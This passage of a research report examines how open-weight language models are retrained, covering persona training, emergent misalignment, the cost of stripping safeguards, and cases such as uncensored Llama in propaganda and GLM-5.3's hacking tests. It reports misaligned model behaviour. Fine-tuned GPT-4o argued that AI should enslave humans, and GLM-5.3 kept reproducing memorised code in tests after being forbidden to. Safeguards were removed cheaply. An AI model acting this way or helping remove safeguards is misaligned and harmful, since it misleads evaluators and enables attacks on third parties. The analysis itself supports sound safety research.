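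In another study, the success of the training seemed to depend on the model's family instead. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wanted models that would take a guaranteed $40 over a coin flip for $100, but would still accept a clearly good bet. They described this character in a constitution and used LoRA to train it into two Gemma and two Qwen models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. All four adopted the character easily when the constitution was in the prompt. After training, both Gemma models roughly matched their prompted versions without needing the constitution in the prompt, while both Qwen models improved early and then stalled.

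Yet the Qwen models did better when the researchers changed the format of the decisions, for example by replacing numerical odds with words such as "likely". The best Qwen versions made the intended choice in 90 and 95 per cent of these cases, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for models trained directly on the original question format. This favours describing a character over training on one kind of task, though as a side effect all four models became more inclined to choose immediate rewards.

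Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution that combined rules about honesty and harm with arbitrary preferences, including one for six particular cheeses. After training, the model almost always chose those cheeses over the alternatives, which it had rarely done before. Its scores for scientific knowledge and instruction-following dipped during training but ended close to where they had started.

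*Story Imprinting* reports using LoRA to fine-tune Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6, the largest model in this group, on stories about characters from different universities who disagreed about charity. The original model favoured helping future generations in 23 per cent of its answers. That rose to 84 per cent after training on stories in which the characters from elite universities held that view, and to 62 per cent when those characters favoured people alive today instead. Training on a comparison set of stories alone raised it to 61 per cent, so much of the change did not depend on which characters held which view.

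LoRA can evidently shift the apparent values of a very large model. But none of these studies repeated all of Maiya and colleagues' tests on a model that large, so nobody knows whether a new persona would hold as firmly in one as it did in the small models.

### When a persona changes by accident

A developer can also change a persona without meaning to. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, arguing that AI should enslave humans and giving malicious advice. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

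*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, reports that the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of questions 20 per cent of the time, while the original never did. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50 per cent, and weaker models hardly showed the effect. The questions were chosen to reveal the problem, so these figures don't predict how often it would occur in normal use.

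In the control experiments, models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a lesson on security. Since the insecure code was identical to that in the main experiment, the difference must come from what the answers implied about the assistant. Slipping a flaw into someone's program is what a malicious person would do, and the model seems to have learned the malice along with the code. This supports Marks and colleagues' explanation of the effect.

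Betley and colleagues also compared the insecure-code models with models trained not to refuse. The insecure-code models still usually refused openly harmful requests but were sometimes hostile in response to innocent ones. The models trained not to refuse complied with harmful requests but did not become broadly hostile. Persona change and safeguard removal can therefore happen separately, and a test for one can miss the other.

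Several groups have since found activity inside models that resembles a hostile persona and grows stronger with bad training data. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a direction in Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity that fits this description. Removing it from a model that had learned to give bad medical advice cut misaligned answers from 21 to 10 per cent, so the direction accounted for much of the behaviour but not all.

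Their main experiment tested whether LoRA and full fine-tuning carry the same risk. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with each method on the same insecure code, and trained matching models on secure code as a control. They then asked the models eight questions unrelated to code and collected 3,200 answers per condition, from four training runs. The LoRA models gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time, and the fully fine-tuned models 0.3 per cent of the time, about the same as the control. In one of the four runs, however, the LoRA model was no worse than its control.

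Smaller adapters produced more misalignment, with a rate of 10.4 per cent for the smallest and 1.3 per cent for the largest, although the larger ones were generally better at the narrow task. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the new skill separately, so training takes the easier route of using a character that the model already contains. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn only the skill.

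This effect depended on the model and the data. It would be worrying if it were general, because LoRA is cheaper than full fine-tuning and is the method most people use. But Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment with adapters of any size. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice made about 22 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, so the training data still needs checking when that method is used.

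Steering is not a simple fix either. When Drake and Eberstadt steered the model away from the hostile direction while training it on the medical data, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent.

Some of this spread may be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to show a persona on one subject, then tested them on others. With full fine-tuning, the rates at which the models showed the persona on trained and untrained subjects often followed a regular mathematical relationship. A developer who knew this relationship could estimate how far a persona had spread without testing every subject.

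### Drift from harmless data

Vennemeyer and colleagues tested the effects of training on harmless tasks, rather than on recognizably bad data such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They trained models on school mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, comparing six training objectives with the same data and LoRA settings. At intervals up to 800,000 tokens, they measured each model's skill, its resistance to prompts designed to get past refusals, and its agreement with statements typical of narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic people.

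In the main experiment, which trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, the training objectives differed little in their effect on safety up to about 50,000 tokens. By 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, ordinary imitation and DPO had made the model agree more with the unpleasant statements and had made it easier to trick. A modest project could reach that point, since 400,000 tokens is about 1,300 answers of 300 tokens each.

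Two objectives produced no measurable persona drift. One penalizes the model for moving away from its original answers. The other, called ORPO, combines imitation of good answers with a preference for them over bad ones. ORPO also allowed the fewest successful tricks at 800,000 tokens (8.7 per cent), but the model solved only 60 per cent of the mathematics problems. With inoculation prompting, which explicitly requests bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model won't show it unasked, 9.3 per cent of tricks succeeded and the model solved 73.5 per cent of the problems. But it did not prevent persona drift, another sign that refusals and persona can change independently.

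The drift was narrow. Scores for toxicity, gender bias and truthfulness stayed mostly stable, so the models had not become generally hostile as Betley and colleagues' models had. Agreeing with a statement in a questionnaire is also weak evidence of how a model treats people. The DPO formula printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, which normally limits how far the trained model can drift from it. If the experiments also left it out, they may overstate the drift that standard DPO would cause.

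### Replaced or covered?

An unmerged LoRA adapter doesn't remove the old persona, since anyone who has the model can restore it by switching the adapter off. It is harder to determine whether the old persona remains in a model whose own weights have been changed.

System prompts can sometimes recover the original persona. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models on self-interested versions of everyday social rules. They gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal a secret, and asked for reasons. With no system prompt, 85 per cent of the altered Llama model's reasons appealed to self-interest, compared with at most 20 per cent of the original's. When a system prompt called for honesty and fairness, all of the altered model's reasons appealed to moral principles. A system prompt calling for self-interest made the original model as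 self-interested as the altered one. Each percentage is based on only about 20 answers, but the changes are too large for chance to explain easily.

In Nguyen and colleagues' study, fine-tuning changed which character appeared by default, but both models could still produce either one. Maiya and colleagues' personas seemed harder to displace, but they tested this by telling the model to stop acting and be itself, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked for a specific rival character. A model whose default has changed may well treat the new persona as itself.

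*Side Effects of Character Training* tested three of Maiya and colleagues' Qwen models, trained to be loving, sarcastic and misaligned, with system prompts for the same three personas, in all nine combinations. Training accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how loving the answers were, and the prompt for 5 per cent. For misalignment, training accounted for 43 per cent and the prompt for 57 per cent. A loving prompt removed most of the misaligned model's bad behaviour, but a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model.

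The likely reason is that the loving persona is consistent with the training Qwen's developer had already given it, while the misaligned one conflicts with that training. A company that makes a model worse by accident may therefore be able to repair much of the harm with a good system prompt. But a system prompt offers no protection against someone who wants a harmful persona, because that person also writes the prompt.

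Trait rankings can't establish how thoroughly a persona has been replaced either. The blogger who trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama also tried reinforcement learning on the 8-billion one. Afterwards, the model's trait preferences had almost no correlation with the original's (0.14), as you would expect after a complete replacement, but its answers had become short and repetitive, often opening with the same words. The blogger concluded that the change was more superficial than the one from DPO and introspection.

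All of these tests can show that the old persona is still there, but none can show that it is gone, because the researchers may not have found the prompt that brings it back. A better test, which Maiya and colleagues did not try, would be to retrain the altered model towards its old persona and count how many examples that takes. If it takes far fewer than it would for a model that never had that persona, something of the old one has survived.

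In a related experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used a constitution to train a persona into gpt-oss-20b, then trained the model further with rewards for breaking the constitution's rules. It learned to break them, in one case more slowly than the original model but eventually to nearly the same extent. Its preference for American companies, which the constitution had also taught, often weakened. But on a set of tasks unlike those in the new training, the model still cheated less than the original did, so part of the persona remained.

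## What does it cost, and who can do it?

Retraining the persona of an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $2 in rented computing, and a careful project, including tests and failed attempts, might cost about $60. Published costs for the largest open-weight models run to thousands of dollars. But only the person who makes a change has to pay, since everyone else can download the result.

### Retraining a small model

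In the last stage of their method, Maiya and colleagues trained each small model to imitate 12,000 transcripts. Suppose each transcript is 2,000 tokens long and the model goes through the set once, which makes 24 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts full fine-tuning at 6 operations per parameter per token, counting additions as well as multiplications. For Llama 3.1 8B, that gives

6 × 8 billion × 24 million ≈ 1.15 × 10^18 operations

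Nvidia's H100, a data-centre graphics chip (GPU) that many companies rent out, can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Real training runs fall well short of that because the chip waits for data part of the time. At 40 per cent of the maximum, the run takes 48 minutes.

The run costs a few dollars at any of the rental prices below. Estimates of the H100's hourly price vary. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for late November, which puts the run at $2.36. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The A100, an older chip, does about a third as much work per second and would need roughly two and a half hours. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*,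 lists it at $1.35 an hour, or about $3.50 for the run.

LoRA at rank 64 cuts the arithmetic by about 30 per cent and brings the cost down to $1.65. The memory it saves matters more. Full fine-tuning typically takes 12 bytes of memory per weight, or 96 gigabytes for this model, and an H100 usually has 80. With LoRA, the frozen weights take 16 gigabytes and the adapter about 2, so the job fits on one H100 with plenty of room for the training text. If the trainer also compresses the frozen weights to 4 bits each, the job fits on many gaming cards, and someone who already owns one pays only for electricity.

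People who don't want to manage a rented chip can pay a company to do the fine-tuning. These services commonly charge by the token. Renting the chip for the LoRA run costs about 7 cents per million tokens, so a service that charged a dollar per million would make a large margin and still bill only $24 for the run.

### What a whole project adds

DPO takes more computation per example than imitation, because each pair has two answers and the reference model has to process both as well. With LoRA, a pair takes about three times as much computation as a single answer of the same length. Training on 10,000 pairs costs about $1 at 500 tokens per answer, including the prompt.

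Producing the answers also costs money. Maiya and colleagues used GLM 4.5 Air to write the chosen ones. overfeed.news' *Z.ai Raises GLM 5.3 Prices on OpenRouter* (2026) lists GLM 4.5 Air at $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.10 per million written on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The small model can write the rejected answers and the transcripts. This takes less than three hours on an H100, at a cautious estimate of 3,000 tokens per second with many requests running at once.

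Maiya and colleagues measured trait preferences with 25,000 comparisons. The table includes the cost of one such test before training and one after, assuming that in each comparison the small model writes 300 tokens, while GLM reads 1,000 and writes 100. It also includes ten training runs that failed or served only to find a good learning rate.

| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating transcripts, with LoRA | 24 million tokens | $1.65 |
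| DPO, with LoRA | 10,000 pairs | $1.00 |
| Failed and exploratory runs | 10 repeats of both steps | $26.50 |
| Chosen answers from GLM 4.5 Air | 5 million tokens read, 5 million written | $6.50 |
| Rejected answers and transcripts | 29 million tokens | $7.90 |
| Testing | 50,000 comparisons | $19.60 |
| Total | | about $63 |

The two training runs that produce the finished model make up about 4 per cent of the total cost. If the rented chip ran at half the assumed speed, the total would rise to about $104. Longer transcripts would also raise it, and getting the settings right at the first attempt would save more than a third.

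These figures leave out people's time. A programmer's wages for one day of refining a persona's description would come to more than everything in the table. However cheap the computing is, someone still has to devise tests and read the results to find out whether the patient tutor is patient with a child who keeps making the same mistake, or whether it has started agreeing with wrong answers to keep the child happy.

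### Larger models

By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 70 billion parameters takes almost nine times as much arithmetic as training one with 8 billion, and would cost about $21 for the same transcripts before any saving from LoRA. Published figures for removing safeguards are a useful check on such estimates, although that work has a different aim. *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70b* (Lermen and Rogers-Smith, 2024) describes using one GPU and a budget of less than $200 to undo the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat, which Meta released in 2023. For Z.ai's much larger GLM-5.3, *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) relays Anthropic's figures of about 2,200 GPU-hours ($4,400), and an estimated 600 GPU-hours ($1,200) for a team that had done it before.

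Both GLM-5.3 figures assume $2 per GPU-hour. At the late November price of an H100, they would be about $6,500 and $1,800. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put the cost of removing safety training from open weights at a few hundred dollars, but they rely on experiments, including Lermen and Rogers-Smith's, with much smaller models. For a model near the frontier, the cost is now at least several times higher.

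GLM-5.3's bill is higher than the number of operations alone would predict. The model has 753 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a network in which only a few parts process each token. According to overfeed.news, about 40 billion parameters are active at a time. The rule of thumb therefore gives only five times as many operations as for the 8-billion-parameter model, and a cost of about $12 for the same 24 million tokens.

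Memory accounts for part of the difference. All 753 billion weights have to be available, even if most are idle at any moment, and at 16 bits each they take about 1,500 gigabytes. It takes 19 H100s just to hold them. The modifier has to rent every chip, and the chips lose time sending data to one another. Trial runs and tests also cost more when each one needs that many chips. The $12 and the $4,400 are not estimates of the same thing, because Anthropic's task was different from imitating transcripts, but the comparison shows that arithmetic alone is a poor way to estimate the cost of working with a very large model.

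Even so, altering a model takes far less compute than building it. Fine-tuning and pre-training both take roughly 6 operations per active parameter per token, so for a given model, the ratio of their compute depends on the amount of text. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. It had pre-trained GLM-5.2 on 28.5 trillion tokens, more than a million times the 24 million in the persona example.

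Pre-training on that much text would take about 4.7 million GPU-hours on H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum, or $9.5 million at $2 an hour. Anthropic's $4,400 is about 0.05 per cent of that. The real gap is wider, because the $9.5 million covers only one successful run and leaves out salaries, data and all the earlier experiments. Someone who modifies the model benefits from that spending without paying for it. Larger models cost more to alter, but they also cost more to build, so the cost of altering them can stay a tiny fraction of the cost of building them.

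### Expertise and the cost of running a model

Anthropic's two figures for GLM-5.3 give a rare indication of how much money experience saves. A team that had done the job before would need about a quarter of the computing, so roughly $3,200 of the $4,400 went on things such a team would not have had to try. This understates the value of expertise, because Anthropic's researchers were not beginners, and an amateur might spend more than they did or give up.

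A shortage of skill may limit misuse more generally. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a source who says that the skill to use AI at scale lags behind the desire to do so. This is one person's impression, and it concerns using models, not retraining them. A lack of skill is also a weaker barrier than a lack of money in one respect, because people can write down what they learn and package it as software, so the next person needs less skill.

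Running a very large model can soon cost more than altering it did. An 8-billion-parameter model runs on an ordinary gaming computer, but a compressed version of GLM-5.3 needs about 464 gigabytes of GPU memory. Nvidia has published a guide to running it across two of its DGX Station workstations. Saxe says in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that someone could run the similarly sized GLM-5.2 privately on eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

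Renting eight H200s would cost about $29 an hour at the October price Mills lists for one variant of the chip, or $55 at the late November price EconoTimes gives. A week of continuous use would cost between $4,900 and $9,200, more than Anthropic spent on altering GLM-5.3. Chip rents were rising in the autumn of 2026, and the H200's rose by nearly 15 per cent in the last full week of November.

But few people need such a machine to themselves. Nvidia's pair of workstations produced up to 608 tokens per second for 16 simultaneous requests, far faster than one person can read. A group could share a machine, or a company could run an altered model and charge for access. In mid-November, OpenRouter customers paid $3.60 per million tokens generated by the standard GLM-5.3, after the price rose overnight from $1.40. A user who pays by the token doesn't need to buy hardware and may not know how large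 the model is.

### Four kinds of user

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use or alter open-weight models into four groups. One group, ordinary users, run models with existing software and do not modify the weights. If they want to get round a refusal, they rely on published tricks, which can be enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. The technique that worked 64 per cent of the time did not change the weights. Ordinary users can also make simple changes to a model's manner by writing a system prompt.

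Skilled developers with one machine can use public tools for LoRA, other fine-tuning and model editing. The $63 project is an example. These developers can work with models well beyond the small ones, because a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 140 gigabytes of GPU memory and a rented machine with eight H100s has 640. An individual blogger, for example, trained a sycophantic persona into the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

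Professional teams can also do full fine-tuning, build agents around a model and optimize the whole system. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 840 gigabytes of memory at 12 bytes per weight. That is more than that eight-GPU machine holds, so it requires several machines or software that moves data on and off the chips. Well-resourced actors have expertise, their own data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. Some could build a capable model from scratch, so a public release mostly saves them time and money.

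The groups reflect differences in skill better than differences in equipment, because anyone with a credit card can rent the kind of machine a professional team uses every day for an afternoon. A skilled developer who wants to alter a larger model can therefore use the same hardware as the group above, but will still lack that group's experience.

### One modifier can supply everyone else

A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result. As Tse and colleagues point out, ordinary users can then download and run it directly. They don't have to understand how the team did it, so the number of skilled people doesn't limit how many people can use the modified model.

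A modified model can be copied like any other digital file, so one team's spending can serve many users. If a team spends $4,400 and 1,000 people download the model, the cost is $4.40 per download, and the team pays it. Vonk reports that modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, share copies and run them where nobody is monitoring.

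Toh and Jain describe how someone downloads a derivative, compresses it, merges it with another model or connects it to tools, and uploads the new version for others to alter again. People may be using a fifth-generation descendant of the model the developer tested. Since each step can change how the model behaves, tests of the original are weak evidence of how the copy on a particular person's computer will behave.

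Redistribution probably matters more for safeguard removal than for personas. Most people who want a model that never refuses want much the same thing, so one good derivative can serve them all. Personas vary more, so a shop that wants an assistant to match its brand, or a parent who wants a tutor for one particular child, may find nothing suitable to download and have to write a prompt or train an adapter. But popular characters, such as a flirtatious companion, can spread just as uncensored models do.

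### Is the barrier higher for the largest models?

Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune.

Some of the evidence supports them. GLM-5.3 cost at least 20 times as much to alter as the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and Anthropic's researchers did the work. Size may also put people off downloading a model. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, GLM-5.3 had 94,403 downloads by 2 September, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version with 321 billion parameters, had 441,348. But the smaller version also has a more standard licence, which may explain some of its popularity. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, because one company can download it once and serve it to thousands of people.

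On the other hand, many hobbyists and criminal groups could afford to spend $1,200 to $4,400. Saxe expects it to be "trivial" to fine-tune GLM-5.2 to agree to any request. Anthropic's use of 2,200 GPU-hours suggests that "trivial" is too strong, at least for a first attempt that has to work well, but not that only a rich company or a government could afford it. The altered copies that appeared within days also suggest that smaller groups can do this, though it isn't clear who made them or how well they worked.

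Both main sources have a commercial interest in the answer. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes large open-weight models, so it benefits if people think those models are hard to misuse. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Vonk notes that GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Still, Anthropic's figures are specific enough for another team to check, while the framework doesn't say how much computing counts as "substantial".

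The claim is more convincing about running the largest models than about altering them. Later users can copy an altered model instead of altering it themselves, but each still needs either hundreds of gigabytes of GPU memory or someone willing to host it. An ordinary user can't run an altered GLM-5.3 on a laptop. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is harder still to alter or run. Compressed to the same degree as GLM-5.3, it would take about 1.7 terabytes of memory, more than the 1.1 terabytes in a machine with eight H200s. Either task would need several machines working together.

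## What harm have altered models done?

The clearest public case of harm from altered open-weight models is propaganda. A pro-Russian network of fake news sites has probably been writing articles with versions of Llama that no longer refuse requests. In tests, open models have shifted people's political opinions and built working cyberattacks, but there is little public evidence of altered models doing either outside tests.

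Safeguard removal and persona change tend to hurt different people. Someone who downloads a model without refusals usually has a use in mind for it, and the victims are others, such as the owners of a hacked company. A harmful persona may instead hurt the user, for example a lonely person whose affectionate AI companion keeps steering them towards a paid upgrade.

### Propaganda from uncensored models

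CopyCop is a network of websites that pose as news outlets. Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, suspects that people in Russia run the network. According to its report *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale*, CopyCop was already using AI heavily in early 2024. The network took articles from real outlets and had language models translate and slant them. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* puts the network's output at over 19,000 articles a month, some of them on sites that imitated the BBC and other established outlets.

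By September 2025 the network had apparently stopped depending on Western AI services for this work. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents evidence that it was running uncensored Llama 3-based models on its own machines. The full report, Recorded Future (2025), identifies two altered versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama as the likely models. An entry in OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) counts more than 300 sites in the network.

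This is a case of safeguard removal. None of these reports describes CopyCop giving Llama a new character, and the pro-Russian slant could come from prompts, as it did in 2024.

It's harder to say how much the altered models added. CopyCop's earlier output averaged about 630 articles a day, and Recorded Future's *Inside the CopyCop Playbook* later reported thousands a day, so production seems to have at least tripled. But CopyCop was already a large operation when it used ordinary AI services, and Recorded Future judged its tactics broadly unchanged, with marginal improvements. The main advantage was probably that no AI company could close the network's account.

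Generating articles costs almost nothing. At 3,000 tokens per second, a single H100 could produce 5,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each in under half an hour. The number of articles is therefore a poor measure of harm, which depends on how many people read and believe them. CopyCop relies on social media influencers and other Russian networks to spread its stories, and an uncensored Llama doesn't provide that distribution.

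### Extremist, criminal and sexual characters

GPT-4chan was an early case of persona change, in which one hobbyist built a convincing extremist persona before DPO existed. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to write like users of the politics board on the forum 4chan, which is notorious for racism. He then let bots running the model post on the board, and they made thousands of posts. Hugging Face eventually blocked downloads of the model. The direct harm was probably small, since the board's readers were used to such posts.

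In 2023 a seller on criminal forums advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware, reportedly built on GPT-J. Some later products with the same name ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral and seem to have relied largely on system prompts, so a product's name is weak evidence that anyone retrained a model.

Sexual role-play is another case where the harm may not have required a retrained persona. In 2025 the security company UpGuard found misconfigured servers that exposed what people were typing into privately run open-weight models. Some of the servers hosted sexual role-play, and a few of the scenarios involved children. The characters came at least partly from prompts. Open weights still mattered, because no company was there to block the conversations.

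### Can training make a model more persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. The researchers recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

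In one experiment, researchers tried to make two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, more persuasive than ordinary chat training had made them. One method was to fine-tune them on about 9,000 conversations that had changed people's minds. The other left the Llama weights unchanged and added a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the second model picked the one to send.

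Fine-tuning raised persuasion by only 0.26 points, which chance could explain. Picking the best reply raised it by 2.32 points. With that method, the small Llama moved opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

This study does not show that anyone can retrain a small model into a highly persuasive one, because the gain came from the model that picked the replies. That model was a version of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI could have refused the job. Collecting tens of thousands of conversations with paid volunteers also costs far more than any training run described so far. However, the researchers tested only fine-tuning by imitation, and another form might work better.

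Once someone has a model that picks good replies, using it is cheap. A seven-turn conversation with 12 candidate replies per turn, each 300 tokens long, takes about 25,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could generate them on a rented H100 for less than a cent, not counting the cost of the model that picks.

The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. Picking the best reply lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning on successful conversations raised it by 4.89. The loss was much larger in some closed models. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

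This is probably because the models persuaded people by making many factual claims. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o received that instruction, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Making things up didn't seem to help in itself. When the largest Llama model was told to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

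Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI combining the most effective choices of model, prompt and training could move opinions by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. After a month, participants who had talked to GPT-4o still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original effect. Tailoring arguments to the person, which many people fear most, added less than a point.

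These are large effects for a nine-minute chat, but the participants had signed up for a paid study. Strangers might not reply to a chatbot at all, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with one.

Later research suggests that AI's ability to persuade has kept growing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that AI was more persuasive than the experts. It also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations, but these reports aren't evidence about altered models. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, closed models argued for political positions when told to, so a campaign may not need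 to retrain a model.

### How good is GLM-5.3 at hacking?

The most serious tests of safeguard removal concern GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026. In September, Anthropic and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published assessments of the model's hacking ability. Vonk compares their figures.

| Tester and test | How it counts success | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
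|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | Complete exploits, every attempt | 12.2% | 13.7% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| Anthropic, 100 open-source tasks | Full takeover of a program | 4% | 6% (Claude Mythos Preview) |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | Best of three attempts, partial credit | 61.1% | 100% (best US result) |
| CAISI, ExploitGym | Best of three attempts, partial credit | 9.4% | 44.4% (best US result) |

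An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner doesn't want, such as reading private files. In Anthropic's version of ExploitBench, a model is given a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript and must build a complete exploit for it. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the public because of its hacking ability.

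The two ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3 look contradictory, but much of the difference comes from the counting. If every attempt had an independent 12.2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in three would be

1 − (1 − 0.122)³ ≈ 0.32

The real increase would be smaller, because a model tends to solve the same easy tasks each time. Partial credit raises the score further, since CAISI gives points for getting halfway to an exploit and Anthropic doesn't.

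Another difference is that Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, a model it had announced in April, while CAISI used the best US results available. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, and Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. So GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos Preview and still be well behind the frontier.

Other estimates of the gap are similar or somewhat larger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. It estimates that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

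Anthropic also ran more realistic tests. One of its researchers had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

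Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so its interpretation deserves some suspicion. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but, as Vonk points out, they don't mention that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. However, Japan's AI Safety Institute, which has no competing product, also found a large jump in ability. It reported in October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

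In the model description hosted by noze, Z.ai says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, so the improvement was partly deliberate.

Some of GLM-5.3's scores may still overstate its ability. The security company Irregular gave it open-source programs with deliberately planted flaws and reviewed how it found them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code memorised from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs examined. The model kept reproducing memorised code even when the testers forbade it. Memorising the original code makes it much easier to spot what someone has changed,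 but it doesn't give an attacker the same help in finding an unknown flaw.

### How much did removing the safeguards add?

Whether altering GLM-5.3 makes it more dangerous depends on how much the original refuses. Anthropic removed the model's refusals for about $4,400, and the share of clearly harmful requests it refused fell from over 90 per cent to between 2 and 12 per cent. Its score on science questions didn't drop. In all 50 runs of a scenario Anthropic simulated, the altered model agreed to attack a critical system.

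But the original model often complied with hacking requests too. Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, moving between several machines and extracting data. Pogorelec reports that this was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model.

These results are compatible because a model can refuse a blunt request to attack a power station and still carry out a technical task that is part of an attack. Similarly, in tests by CAISI and the UK's AISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. CAISI's earlier *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

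Removing safeguards probably matters less for skilled attackers, who can break a job into technical steps, than for people who would ask directly for what they want. It may also matter more for models with stricter safety training than GLM-5.3. For hacking, releasing a capable model with weak refusals may cause most of the harm that removing its safeguards would.

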